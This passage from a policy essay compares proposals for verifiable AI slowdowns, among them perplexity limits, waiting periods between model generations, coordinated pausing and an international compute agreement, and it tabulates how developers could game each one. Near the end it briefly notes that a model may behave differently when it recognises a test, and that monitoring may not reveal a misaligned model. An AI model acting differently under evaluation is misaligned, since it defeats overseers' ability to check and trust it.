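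It is also hard to know where to set the limits. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so scores have a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Lowering a score from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Pachocki warns that small gains near the floor could mean larger jumps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits might allow increasingly large jumps.

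A low score by itself shows only capability, but once a limit is set, staying above it is a form of restraint. An evaluator could report only whether a developer had fallen below the limit. Close competitors would then learn less about each other's strength than they do from OpenAI's published figures.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November builds on this proposal with two principles. The first limits how far AI may get ahead of people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor the model.

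A developer could meet that condition with a misaligned model, because monitoring only gives people a better chance of noticing misalignment. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement, but its statement doesn't specify who would judge or what the penalty would be. If each developer judged its own safeguards, its rivals would still have to trust its assessment.

### Waiting before a model builds its successor

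Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build future ones, but the wait doesn't apply to safety research. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it gives people time to study the new model and keeps the cycle from accelerating out of control. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

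A fixed wait slows developers proportionally more when they build each generation faster. If building takes 180 days, a 14-day wait adds 8% to the time per generation and a 75-day wait adds 42%. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same waits add 47% and 250%. Even if building took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

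The wait therefore has little effect today but would matter a lot if AI did most of the work of building its successors. In the meantime, developers could keep using people and older models.

A developer could also use a model before its training was officially finished, or split a large advance into small updates that each seemed too minor to count. The exemption for safety research is another weakness, since some safety research also improves capabilities. Checking compliance would require internal records of which model did what. METR's team might be able to get these records at Anthropic, but OpenAI's assessors aren't tasked with getting them.

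Anthropic faces no outside penalty for breaking its own rule, though Congress could create one. Amodei's wider plan goes further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants it to be possible to block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. In June, he had asked only for a power to block or deter deployment, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Of the companies' proposals, his wider plan has the clearest consequences for failure.

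Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments and tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. thezvi supports these but doubts they would constrain companies, because a company could write a report that met the legal requirements and make its real decisions some other way. He thinks Anthropic has already shown it would do this, by writing a safety framework for a California law that is separate from its own policy.

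Some politicians consider the whole approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Pauses that cover everyone

In the 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, suggested that one company's failed safety test should stop its competitors too. A developer whose model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities would stop developing and deploying it. Other developers would hear about the result and stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate safeguards in place.

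This could make developers more honest about what they find. In the base example, a developer that discovers a danger while both are racing gets 10 if it stops alone and 20 if it hides the discovery and carries on. If its report stops both developers, it gets 47.5.

But a rival that only pretended to stop would get 40 in the base example, or 56 if it were the sceptic who puts the danger from a lone racer at 30%. So the scheme needs evidence of restraint as well as evidence of danger. A rival could also claim that its model wasn't "similar", a term that Alaga and Schuett leave for others to define.

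The scheme has four proposed versions. In the first three, developers would pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, or use a common auditor and all stop based on its findings. In the fourth, the law would require them to run tests and pause if they found a danger. Only the fourth would bind a developer that didn't want to take part.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further by proposing a verified five-year pause by the United States and China. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, each country would have about 1,000 times as much by the end of the pause, which would leave far less time to respond to cheating.

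The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to postpone superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some existing models exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

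Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the higher limit. Someone with 50 such groups in different places could reach it in about two weeks if the groups worked together efficiently. The coalition would therefore also have to track chips through the supply chain and search for hidden ones.

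The agreement would also ban research towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, which is harder to check than the use of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would still consider it undesirable if every relevant developer joined. In January, Amodei agreed that a pause by everyone would be better for the world. But in November his objections included the benefits of AI and his belief that AI can be built safely, which both apply no matter who joins.

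### Would antitrust law allow it?

Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause. Felstead (2026) then argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

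Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid some of the legal problems by reporting test results to a third party, which would then notify the other developers. A company could also decide on its own to slow down after reading a public report on a rival. This would probably carry less legal risk than making a deal with the rival, but the company would have less reason to expect the rival to stay slow.

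A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree. That is one reason Amodei's proposals depend on Congress. They also depend on a president who has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

### Developers that stay out

Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He is right if that company's AI is close to the most advanced, but a slowdown might continue even if a company with weaker AI refused to join.

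Suppose the leader in a race slows down while a much weaker developer keeps going. The leader still has a 60% chance of winning, and the danger is 30% because the other developer's models are less capable. The leader's expected value is then 42. If it raced too, its chance of winning might rise to 90%, but the danger would rise to 60% and its expected value would fall to 36. The leader should therefore slow down, at least until the other developer gets close.

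China is the most important case. If American companies had to wait 75 days between generations and Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, a lead of six and a half months would disappear during the third generation. With a 14-day wait, it would last about 14 generations. This calculation is pessimistic because Chinese companies learn from American ones and would probably slow down somewhat too.

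Amodei wants to protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. This could give American companies more time, but it gives China no reason to slow down and could make a later agreement harder by adding to Chinese suspicion of the American slowdown. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem by putting China in charge alongside the United States, but that would be much harder to achieve.

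Open-weight models, whose developers publish their weights, pose a different problem. They are unusually easy to check, because anyone can download one and measure its perplexity, but if a model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall all the copies. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that developers who join their scheme should not publish the weights of frontier models. This would be a lot to ask of companies whose business depends on publishing weights, and outsiders still couldn't run the check on models those companies hadn't released.

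### Would common limits protect the leaders?

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that would protect it from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he calls Amodei's proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in line while China wins. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let the leaders shut out newcomers.

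Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The mandatory tests he proposed in June would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. That limit answers the complaint for most start-ups, but not for one about to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

The strength of Sacks's complaint depends on the rule. Expensive tests are hardest on small companies, and equal waiting periods tend to keep developers in the same order. A perplexity limit lets the others catch up, because the leader has to stop first. The complaint is therefore strongest against mandatory testing and weakest against OpenAI's proposal.

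Le Pogam also worries about the officials who could stop a model, and complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping them aligned. Amodei's June proposal does include some protection, since it would limit the government's power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse) and require measures against political favouritism. A rival would need the same protection, because it wouldn't trust a regulator that might favour the president's allies.

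### What evidence would each proposal supply?

| Proposal | Kind of evidence | Who sees it | An easy way to game it | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Restraint, alignment and danger | METR, then the public after redactions | Keep work away from the team | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's assessors | Alignment and danger | The assessors, then the public after redactions | Keep the scope narrow | Bad publicity |
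| Perplexity limit | Restraint | Whoever runs the test | Improve the model after pretraining | No agreed penalty |
| Waiting period | Restraint | People with access to internal records | Label the work as safety research | No penalty unless Congress creates one |
| Coordinated pausing | Danger | Other developers, perhaps through an auditor | Claim that a model isn't similar | Public pressure, or legal penalties in one version |
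| Plan A and MIRI's agreement | Restraint | The governments taking part | Hide chips or improve algorithms | Depends on the agreement, possibly sanctions |

Evidence of restraint could come from METR's team at Anthropic, a perplexity limit, a waiting period or an international agreement, but only METR's team can already supply it to outsiders. Evidence of alignment comes mainly from the evaluators at both companies, and it has the usual weakness that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

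None of the proposals would prove to a rival that a model is aligned. Nor would they make a developer slow down if it doubts the danger and shares no regulator with its rivals. The checks already in place also don't extend across national borders. A Chinese developer that wanted to know whether Anthropic had slowed down would have to trust an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose, and Anthropic can't use any of these checks to find out what the Chinese developer is doing.
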